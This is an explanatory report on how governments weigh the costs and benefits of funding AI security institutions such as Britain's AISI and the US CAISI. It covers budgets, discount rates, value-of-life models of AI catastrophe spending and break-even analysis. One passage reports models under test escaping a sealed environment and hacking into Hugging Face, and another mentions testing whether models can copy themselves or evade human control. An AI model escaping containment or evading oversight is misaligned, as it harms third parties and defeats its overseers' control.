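# Cost-benefit arguments for early public spending on AI security institutions

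## What governments are paying for and how costs and benefits are compared

AI security institutions are public bodies that test advanced AI systems, study the risks those systems pose or prepare defences against them. Britain and the United States announced the first ones in 2023. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Taxpayers fund these bodies now, while any benefit comes later and is mostly harm prevented, such as a cyberattack that fails or a dangerous flaw that a company fixes before releasing a model. Nobody can observe that benefit directly, so the case for the spending rests on estimates, which finance ministries have standard rules for making.

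### What the money buys

The AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before and after companies release them, and reports its findings to British policymakers and allied governments. Its researchers study how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well a company's safeguards hold up against misuse, and whether a model could copy itself or evade human control. The institute also provides free testing software and has more than £15m for research grants. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the institute's change of name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. According to the release, the institute does not work on bias or freedom of speech, and has a new criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office.

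An AI security institution has up-front costs and running costs. Before it produces anything, it has to recruit specialists, secure computing equipment and build its first tests, and a government that changes its mind gets little of that money back. The running costs are the salaries, computing time and contracts it needs each year to test new models and report on them.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published the most detailed breakdown of costs. It priced each of CAISI's tasks and estimated that a fully equipped centre would need $84m a year. Most of that would go on staff. A technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of roughly $195,000. Computing adds only 8% to the cost of staff and overheads, and outside contracts and grants add 10%. Developing tests and standards would take $24.6m of the total, and running the tests and monitoring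 the field would take $13.7m.

The think tank expects the work of building tests to come early, because a finished test "can run for many years before needing major updates". Engineers could then move on to running the tests. Many years is a generous assumption, because the think tank itself describes tests for hidden backdoors as an open research problem and says evaluators have to experiment with each model to find out the most it can do. If a test needs major updates after a year or two, much of the apparent up-front cost will recur.

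AISI's accounts also omit the cost of the public computing facilities it uses. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5bn of these facilities, which other programmes pay for. AISI's use leaves less computing time for other researchers, so a full appraisal would count that time as a cost of the institute.

### Budgets from 2023 to 2026

British spending began in April 2023, when the government announced £100m for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute now reports funding of £66m per financial year and more than 100 technical staff.

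On 24 October 2026, four days before its annual budget, the UK government set out a much larger package of AI security funding. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) puts the total at around £600m and lists the parts. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports the same breakdown of the biosecurity money.

| Item in the October 2026 package | £m |
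|---|---|
| Cyber defence (National Cyber Shield; National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre) | 130 |
| AISI, additional funding | 120 |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 |
| Fund for British robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing | 60 |
| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 |
| Local AI work under regional mayors | 30 |
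| Research on the economic impact of AI | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI solutions to public policy problems | 15 |

The items add up to £621m. About a third of that, £206m, is for industrial policy, economic research and support for local projects. The security items come to £415m, and AISI and the new laboratory together receive £220m. Dividing the benefits of AI security institutions by the full "£600m package" therefore understates their benefit-cost ratio.

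The government's headline figure of £120m for AISI also needs care because it comes without a stated period. Spread over three years, it would add £40m a year to the institute's present budget, an increase of about 60%. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, already ranks AISI as the best-funded government agency whose main job is regularly evaluating cutting-edge models.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation that uses AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reproduces the government's description of the lab, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200m between them, largely as credits for the use of their models. An economist would not count those credits as £200m of resources, because they are valued at the companies'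 selling prices and the service may cost much less to supply.

CAISI has a far smaller budget than AISI. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reported that the fiscal 2026 spending agreement set aside $55m for NIST's AI research, including up to $10m for CAISI. The usual estimate of CAISI's budget, which the Institute for Progress also uses, is about $15m because it adds one year's share of a $10m loan from a federal technology fund. At the exchange rate in Collins's report, AISI's £66m is worth about $88m, nearly six times CAISI's $15m.

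For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the president requested $27m, made up of a base of $11m and a further $16m for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Congress must both authorise a programme and appropriate the money, and it has finished neither.

Roll Call (2026) reported in June that the House Science Committee had unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise $20m a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks that is too little. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he proposed raising it to $100m but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. At a hearing the following month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed that CAISI could use more money,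 since it competes for staff with companies that pay far better.

The House committee reported its appropriations bill in May, and the Senate Appropriations Committee released its own in November. The Senate committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1bn for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills by the start of the fiscal year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law that runs to 11 December 2026 keeps spending largely at the previous year's level, which would mean about $10m a year for CAISI.

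President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced on 4 October 2026 and which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads, does not change these numbers. The administration has attached no public budget to it. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. It will coordinate existing agencies, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not serve as a research laboratory.

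Other governments have started on a similar or smaller scale. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and gave it A$29.9m. The European Commission's AI Office, which has more than 125 staff, is harder to compare because it also enforces the EU's AI Act. Its total budget includes the cost of regulation, so it would overstate what Europe spends on testing.

### Why public money at all

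AI companies have reasons to make their products safe, since a bad failure loses them customers and may bring lawsuits. The economic argument for public spending is that these reasons are too weak, and it starts from the nature of safety knowledge.

Economists call such knowledge a public good because one person's use of it leaves just as much for others, and whoever pays for it cannot easily charge everyone who benefits. For example, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies shut down websites on 22 October, in the week of the British announcement, after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on. Whoever pays to find such a flaw and publishes a repair protects every site that runs on PHP but can charge very few of them. A private firm that compares its own costs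 with its own gains will therefore do less of this work than the public would want.

*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies the argument to what it calls assurance science, research into how to find faults in AI systems and make the systems reliable. Competition pushes companies to spend on more capable models first. The research is also hard and its payoff uncertain, so even a willing company may hold back. The group cites as precedents the Human Genome Project and the medical research of the US National Institutes of Health, which it says increased the number of patents without displacing private investment.

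The incident in the paper's title illustrates a further reason for public involvement, which is that developers may not bear all the harm their models cause. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another company, which hosts AI models and tools. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a safety test costs £5m and cuts the expected harm from a model by £20m, but the developer would bear only a fifth of that harm. The test would save the developer only £4m, so it skips the test, and society forgoes a net gain of £15m.

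For these reasons the market will probably spend too little, but a government laboratory is not necessarily the best remedy. A government could make developers liable for the harm they cause, require them to pay for outside testing, or fund a public institute with a levy on the industry. Each of these would place more of the cost on the companies that create the risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for research programmes, so its reasoning applies only partly to a body like CAISI, which mainly does testing. The case for public testing is strongest where the testing draws on things companies lack, such as classified intelligence about weapons, or where the public needs a result from someone other than the company that sells the product.

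Public money can also pay for work that would have gone ahead anyway, in which case it buys nothing extra, however valuable the work is. AISI's grant rules therefore give priority to proposals that would not go ahead without its support (DSIT, 2025).

### The basic measures

The benefit of an AI security institution is the harm it prevents, which is the loss without the spending minus the loss with it. Neither loss is known in advance, so analysts use expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a cyberattack would cost the country £4bn and has a 3% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £120m a year. If an institution's work reduces that chance to 2%, the expected loss falls to £80m, so the institution's benefit is £40m a year.

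That £40m never appears in anyone's accounts. If the chance of an attack is 3% each year, there is a 67% probability that thirteen years would pass without one even if the government spent nothing. Neither a decade without an attack nor a single attack is therefore good evidence of whether an institution worked.

When the harm includes deaths, analysts convert them into money using the value of a statistical life. This is based on what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not on the worth of a particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2m to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is £2m. British transport appraisals use a figure slightly above that, while the US Department of Transportation uses more than $13m. This difference alone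 can make the same institution, with the same effect on the same risk, look several times more valuable in a US analysis than in a British one.

Costs and benefits also arrive at different times. Discounting reduces future sums by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, the discount rate, so that an analyst can set them beside present ones. A benefit B that arrives in t years has, at a discount rate r, a present value of

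B / (1 + r)^t

The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of a project's benefits divided by the present value of its costs. A ratio above 1 means the project is worth more than it costs. This is a weak test when projects compete for limited money. The UK's Department for Transport, for instance, classes a ratio between 1 and 1.5 as low value for money.

### The official rules

In Britain the rules are in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending proposals. Its standard discount rate is 3.5% a year after inflation for the first 30 years, and lower after that. Most of the 3.5% reflects an expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will mean less to them. One percentage point allows for the risk that a catastrophe or upheaval will wipe out a project's returns, which fits awkwardly with appraising an institution meant to make catastrophes less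 likely. The rate for effects on health and life is 1.5%, so an avoided death twenty years from now keeps far more of its value than an avoided financial loss.

In the United States, two circulars from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set out the discount rates. Circular A-94 covers the analysis of federal programmes, so it is the relevant one for a body like CAISI. Its 1992 text sets a base discount rate of 7% after inflation, roughly what private investment earned before tax. Circular A-4 covers the analysis of regulations, and under its 2003 text agencies report results at both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration rewrote both in November 2023 with much lower rates, including 2% in A-4. An executive order of January 2025 instructed OMB to revoke the new A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, and federal agencies returned to the older A-94 and its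 7% rate the same year. Neither circular binds Congress, which can fund CAISI at any level without a benefit-cost analysis.

Both countries' rules focus on effects on their own residents. This fits poorly with the public-good argument, because a test that AISI publishes helps Canadians and Kenyans as much as the British. A national appraisal leaves most of that benefit out of its main result, and if all governments reason this way, together they will spend too little.

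### The same project at two discount rates

Suppose a government spends £300m today on an institution that produces no benefits for two years and then £40m a year from year 3 to year 15. The benefits add up to £520m before discounting.

| | At 3.5% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of the £40m from year 3 | £36.1m | £32.7m |
| Present value of the £40m from year 15 | £23.9m | £14.5m |
| Present value of all thirteen years | £385m | £292m |
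| Benefit-cost ratio | 1.28 | 0.97 |

At the British discount rate, the project's benefits exceed its costs by £85m, but at the American rate they fall short by £8m, even though the institution does the same work in both cases. The project breaks even at a discount rate of about 6.6%.

The example puts the whole cost at the start, which overstates the present value of the cost for a body whose largest expense is salaries. If the government instead pays £60m now and £60m in each of the next four years, the present value of the cost at 7% falls to £263m, and the project passes under the American rule as well. The result can therefore depend on how costs are divided between up-front and running costs, and it can also depend on when the benefits begin. If the institution takes longer to become effective and the £40m a year begins in year 6, still ending in year 15, the benefits are worth £280m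 at 3.5%. That is less than the original £300m outlay, so the project fails under the British rule too.

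## The case from the value of lives

The worked example above assumed a benefit of £40m a year. Economists who think governments spend far too little on AI risk derive the benefit from the number of people a catastrophe could kill. They take the value of a statistical life, which agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules, and apply it to a risk to the whole population. Richard Posner, an American judge, took an early version of this approach in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

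### The comparison with Covid

The best-known version for AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. It starts from the Covid pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans limited their economic activity in response, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP as a result. Many AI researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at least as high, so a similar sacrifice to reduce it might be worthwhile.

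Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, since nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also questions the comparison, because people could count Covid deaths and the cost of the response was fairly clear, while both the danger from AI and the remedy are much vaguer.

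The value of a statistical life yields a large estimate more directly. At $10m per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $86,000). The payment protects all of a person's remaining years, so it makes sense to spread it over time. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spreading the payment over that period comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

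That 5% is an upper limit, because it is what people would pay to remove the risk completely. It also applies the $10m figure to a much larger risk than the ones such figures usually come from, which are around 1 in 10,000. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times larger. Jones's formal model allows for this by having each further dollar of lost consumption reduce welfare by more than the last.

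### The rule for how much to spend

In the model, a typical person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of the current period, with a probability δ(x) that falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the satisfaction from the whole of later life and β discounts it to the present. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good in either use:

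u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of spending, multiplied by what survival is worth. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

x / c = [−δ′(x)x / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV / u′(c)c]

If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, x / c is the same as s / (1 − s). In words, then:

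s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of future life relative to current consumption

Effectiveness is an elasticity here, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a low value, so that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. He sets the risk at 1% over two decades. For the value of life he divides $10m by annual consumption of $56,000 per head, which gives about 180. The result is

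0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

In a January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least this much of GDP. By March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

The caution is sensible because the rule describes the best level of spending once a society has reached it, and the effectiveness of spending changes on the way there. An elasticity of 0.01 is a guess about how well the last dollar would work at a level of spending that no country has come near. To go further, Jones needs an assumption about how money affects risk at every level of spending.

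### What Jones assumes about effectiveness

He assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀, which is 1% in the baseline. Jones sets φ, the share of that risk that spending can remove, at one half. He sets α, the speed at which spending removes it, by assuming that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Spending that much would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, according to slides he presented in August 2025.

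These numbers are round figures in the middle of a wide range, and none comes from data on safety research or testing. Jones varies them to see how much the answer changes. The table gives most of his scenarios, each of which changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the baseline, including its ten-year period.

| Scenario | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
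| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| Value of a statistical life of $5m | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| Future people count as well, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5 | 0.56 |

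Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain values at random, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

In a third of the original runs, however, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is small, when little of it is removable or when money removes it too slowly. In Jones's test, spending is worthwhile only if ξ × T × W is greater than 1, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the length of the period in years, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a share of one year's GDP. The baseline result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money works a fifth as well, the result drops to 0.6 and the best amount is zero. The best amount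 is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1%.

Jones stands by his conclusion. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", and put the optimum at 1% of US GDP or more, over $310bn a year. By comparison, DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100m on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024.

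### A problem with the annual figures

The annual percentages are inconsistent with the totals behind them. In the baseline, people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. Yet in the model they pay 15.8% of GDP in each of ten years, or 158% of a year's GDP, to eliminate two-thirds of it. At today's GDP per head, that spending comes to about $136,000 a person. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth $33,000 at $10m a life. The spending also exceeds the benefit in every other scenario in the table.

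The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. A period in the baseline lasts ten years, so one unit of income is ten years' GDP, but the value of life enters the equation as 180 single years of consumption. Putting both in the same unit divides the value of life by ten. The T then drops out of Jones's test, and the baseline scores 0.3 instead of 3. At that score, the best amount to spend is zero. On his middle assumptions about effectiveness, even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents.

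The simple rule needs the same correction, because its result is a total for the whole period. Multiplying an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth $10m gives $1,000 a person. Spread over ten years, that is $100 a person annually, or about $34bn a year for the United States, roughly 0.1% of GDP. This is still more than 2,000 times CAISI's budget of about $15m, so Jones may well be right that the United States spends far too little. But the model does not justify spending 1% of GDP a year, and even the smaller figure depends on the guess that effectiveness is 0.01.

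The economist Judith Chevalier, who wrote the published comment on the chapter, accepts its broad conclusion. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she calls it seemingly "incontrovertible" that society should invest significantly more, given what experts forecast. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a larger figure than Jones's headline 1%. It finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, even if the relevant risks were only 1%. However, the planner compares a risky future with one in which catastrophe is impossible. The 10% is therefore the value of complete safety, which no government can achieve, and it doesn't measure what a partial and uncertain reduction in risk is worth.

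### A package with a price

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a more concrete proposal, with a list of measures and their estimated cost, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and some argue for preventing catastrophes mainly because extinction would stop vast numbers of future people from ever living. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot act on that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now for tiny reductions in risk. They also think governments do not need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only the present generation already supports spending much more.

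"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

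Two steps in this calculation are generous. Ord's 10% for AI is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Such a catastrophe might leave people alive but permanently powerless, yet the calculation treats every case as killing billions. The calculation also assumes a constant risk per decade, which is doubtful. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous years for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, but reply that the world will probably be better prepared by then.

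Their package would cost the United States $319.6bn over ten years:

| Item | $bn over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, on the model of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | 176.4 |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | 122.4 |
| AI safety research and governance | up to 10 |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to 10 |
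| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |

They round the price up to $400bn and assume that the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. Multiplying that reduction by five-ninths and by 330 million Americans gives an expected 181,500 lives saved. At $7m each, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27tn. Even if the government pays the entire cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year leaves a benefit of $646bn, about 1.6 times the cost.

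These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the effect. With that estimate, the department's main value of $11.8m per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit-cost ratio exceeds 20. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cautious test even without counting benefits to people born later.

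The effect on risk remains a judgement, and a reduction of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of all the risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. Estimates also differ widely. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400bn would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.0045 points. The comparison is inexact because Shulman and Thornley's package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, but even their cautious figure implies that each dollar reduces risk over 20 times as much. This difference explains most of why their package passes a cost-benefit test while Jones's baseline, with its units corrected, fails. Neither estimate is based on measurements of what earlier safety spending achieved.

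The case for the pandemic measures is stronger. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16tn, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32bn a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. The world has had about one pandemic this bad per century, so a cut of that size would remove only a fifth of the yearly risk. The argument does not depend on forecasting something that has never happened, whereas the $10bn for AI has no comparable record to support it.

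### What spending on asteroids implies

Chevalier tests the large sums against what governments do about asteroids, another threat to everyone. An asteroid could destroy a city or, much less probably, civilisation. NASA, the US space agency, set up a planetary defence office and in 2022 showed that a spacecraft could change an asteroid's path.

She estimates the yearly chance of an asteroid strike that would destroy all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at a cost she generously estimates at $3bn. The country has paid around $0.75m per life, a tenth of the $7.5m that Jones's approach implies for a danger ten years off. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other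 countries spend almost nothing.

Chevalier offers two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case multiplying the value of a statistical life by the number of deaths overstates the loss. Or they may care a great deal but find very small probabilities hard to judge. Survey evidence fits the second explanation better, since 60% of American adults in a 2023 poll thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. Countries can also let others pay for asteroid defence, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, where a country that holds back also gives up immediate profits.

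The comparison is evidence against any forecast that governments will spend on Jones's scale, but it is a weaker objection to the claim that they should. Chevalier allows that his calculations may be right about what a government ought to do. A low cost per life can also mean that NASA found a cheap solution. Her $0.75m is an average, and it shows what Americans think a life is worth only if the next $3bn would have bought as much safety as the first. If it would have bought much less, stopping after the first was reasonable. She notes that dropping the assumption of equal returns would raise the implied value, though she thinks spending is probably still low.

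Even at $0.75m per life, Jones's low values for effectiveness (0.01) and risk (1%) would justify spending $75 a person, or about $25bn for the United States.

### Packages that pass on average

A reply to Shulman and Thornley on an online forum raises a more practical objection. Their ratio of 1.6 is an average over $400bn, but cost-benefit analysis should judge each part of a package by its marginal benefit, meaning what the next dollar adds. Suppose the best $200bn of measures delivers 0.08 of the 0.1 points and the other $200bn delivers 0.02. The first half is then worth $517bn and the second $129bn. The package as a whole passes, but the second half is worth less than it costs, so a government following the rules would fund only the first.

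Shulman and Thornley illustrate diminishing returns with a hypothetical engineered germ. They imagine a 10% chance that it infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but whichever came second would remove only 0.25. The value of further spending therefore depends on what the government has already funded.

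Their best answer is that the ratio of 1.6 is a lower bound. If the package lowers the risk by 0.5 points, as they believe, the weaker half in the example above returns more than three times its cost. The ratio also leaves out smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent. This is a reasonable defence of most of the package, but it depends on the 0.5-point estimate, and an official who doubts that estimate has no reason to accept the weaker half.

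The same forum reply points out that the argument is weaker outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and a much lower official value of a statistical life, so it captures far less of the benefit. With 69 million people, £2m per life and the Treasury's 1.5% discount rate for health, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about £66bn to Britain, while the package costs around £300bn. At 0.5 points the benefit only just exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost, which would make the package good value for each of them. That is true if they can reach an agreement, but the asteroid figures give little reason to expect one.

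### From a national total to one institution

A government that accepts it should spend 1% of GDP on reducing AI risk would still not know whether to fund an AI security institution. Jones's model uses a single quantity, x, to represent every possible way of lowering the risk, and he ends his slides by asking which ways would work. His suggestions include slowing AI down, concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research, and taxing the chips that AI runs on, but not a public testing body. Shulman and Thornley include up to $10bn for research on AI safety and governance in general, but they do not estimate how much of the 0.1 points it would provide.

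Some of the most effective measures may not involve public spending. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, most of the cost of safety is lost economic growth, as it was in the pandemic. Jones's figure of 4% of GDP for Covid was a cost of this kind. A testing institute neither causes such a loss nor achieves what a slowdown would, so a benefit-cost ratio for slowing AI down cannot be used to judge whether the institute repays its budget.

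More money could also do harm. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a discussion of Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter notes that people in the field often accuse each other of making the danger worse, and fears that spending $100bn a year could leave the world less safe than spending nothing. A testing body might cause harm on a small scale if a dangerous model passed its tests and the company became falsely confident in it. In Jones's formula, more spending always lowers the risk, so the formula excludes this possibility.

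The return on total spending reveals little about the return on CAISI, whose $15m is about 0.005% of the $310bn a year that Jones recommends. If a programme of that size returned three times its cost overall, Congress could abolish CAISI or double its budget and the ratio would barely change. Even if Jones is wrong and the best national total is only $100m a year, CAISI could still be an excellent use of $15m, provided its tests find flaws that companies would otherwise have missed and the companies then fix them.

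## The case from break-even analysis

Break-even analysis calculates how much harm an institution would have to prevent to justify its cost. Officials can then judge whether preventing that much harm is plausible, which is often easier than estimating how much the institution will actually prevent.

### The calculation

An institution costs C a year and guards against an event that has probability p each year and would cause a loss L. The expected loss is pL. If the institution cuts it by a fraction f, the yearly benefit is f × pL, and the institution breaks even when that equals C:

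f = C / (pL)

The break-even calculation uses, as an example, the $84m a year that the Institute for Progress proposes for a fully equipped CAISI. The last column repeats the calculation for CAISI's present budget of about $15m.

| Event | Expected loss a year | Cut needed at $84m | Cut needed at $15m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn loss, 1% a year | $1bn | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| $100bn loss, 0.1% a year | $100m | 84% | 15% |
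| $1tn loss, 0.1% a year | $1bn | 8.4% | 1.5% |
| $100bn loss, 0.05% a year | $50m | 168% | 30% |

In the last row, the $84m centre cannot break even, because it would have to prevent more than the whole loss. Break-even analysis can therefore be enough to rule out a proposal. It can also come close to justifying one. In the first row, the $15m budget breaks even if it cuts the loss by 1.5%, which even a pessimist about government testing might think achievable.

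C can include more than the budget. If testing delayed a model worth $10bn a year to its users by one week, the delay would cost about $190m, more than twice the $84m. This cost depends on how the testing is organised, because a centre that tests while the company finishes its own preparations may cause no delay.

The loss in the denominator should include only harm that the institution could reduce. If half of a $1bn expected loss would come from models that CAISI never tests, such as those of uncooperative foreign developers, the centre has to cut the other half by 16.8% to break even on $84m.

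Most of the disagreement is about p. Two officials may accept the same budget and the same $100bn loss, yet one thinks the event has a 1% chance each year and the other thinks 0.1%. To justify the budget, the first needs to believe the centre would cut the risk by 8.4% and the second by 84%, so the first will probably approve it and the second will not. The formula can't be used to tell which of them is right, and experience provides evidence very slowly. Someone who began by thinking the two probabilities equally likely, and then saw ten years pass without a disaster, should still give the higher one a 48% chance of being correct.

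An official who is unsure which view is right can combine them by averaging the two probabilities. An even chance of 1% and 0.1% comes to 0.55% a year, so the expected loss is $550m and the centre has to cut it by about 15% to break even. Averaging the two thresholds instead gives 46%, which overstates the reduction needed. Most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the higher probability is correct. Doubt about whether the risk is serious therefore does much less to weaken the case for spending than certainty that it is small.

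### Border documents after 2001

American agencies had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations long before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the security rules that followed were hard to assess this way. Officials could estimate what a rule would cost airlines, ports or travellers, but they had no record from which to calculate the chance of another large attack, and terrorists choose their targets partly in response to the defences. The 2003 text of Circular A-4 allowed an agency that could not put a value on a benefit to calculate how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost. Homeland security officials came to rely heavily on this method.

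In 2008, for example, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette, of the US research organisation RAND, published a break-even analysis of a border-document rule in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The rule, the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, required Americans returning by land from Canada or Mexico to carry a passport or an approved substitute. Previously, they had often needed no passport. Willis and LaTourrette took their estimate of terrorism losses from a model that Risk Management Solutions had built for insurers. The model covers many possible attacks and relies on expert judgement for their probabilities.

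Willis and LaTourrette put the expected loss from terrorism in the United States at $2.7bn to $5.2bn a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. The rule would have to cut that loss by 7% to 13% to cover its cost, which implies a cost of roughly $350m a year. They also calculated the break-even reduction for other levels of risk. It was 14% to 26% if the expected loss was half as large, and 3.5% to 6.6% if it was twice as large.

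Even the middle range would be hard to achieve, because it is a share of the loss from all terrorism in the country. A document check at land crossings can do little about an attacker who was born in the United States or who arrives by air with a valid visa. It may also lead some attackers to take another route, so stopping a person at the border may prevent less harm than it seems to. The same problem arises with AI if someone who fails to get help from a well-guarded model can get it from another.

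The border study gives a range of conditions under which the rule's benefits would cover its costs, and readers can compare those conditions with their own view of the threat. It does not establish that the conditions hold. Agencies can easily confuse showing that a rule could break even with showing that it does, particularly when a law already requires them to issue it. John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied similar tests to American counterterrorism spending as a whole and concluded that most of the increase after 2001 failed them.

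The insurers' model also offers a way to estimate L before a disaster. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer would calculate the claims from a specified event, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a payment system for three days, which would replace a round number for L with an itemised estimate. However, claims leave out uninsured losses, and the insurer would need separate grounds for estimating the event's probability.

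### Two RAND studies on AI

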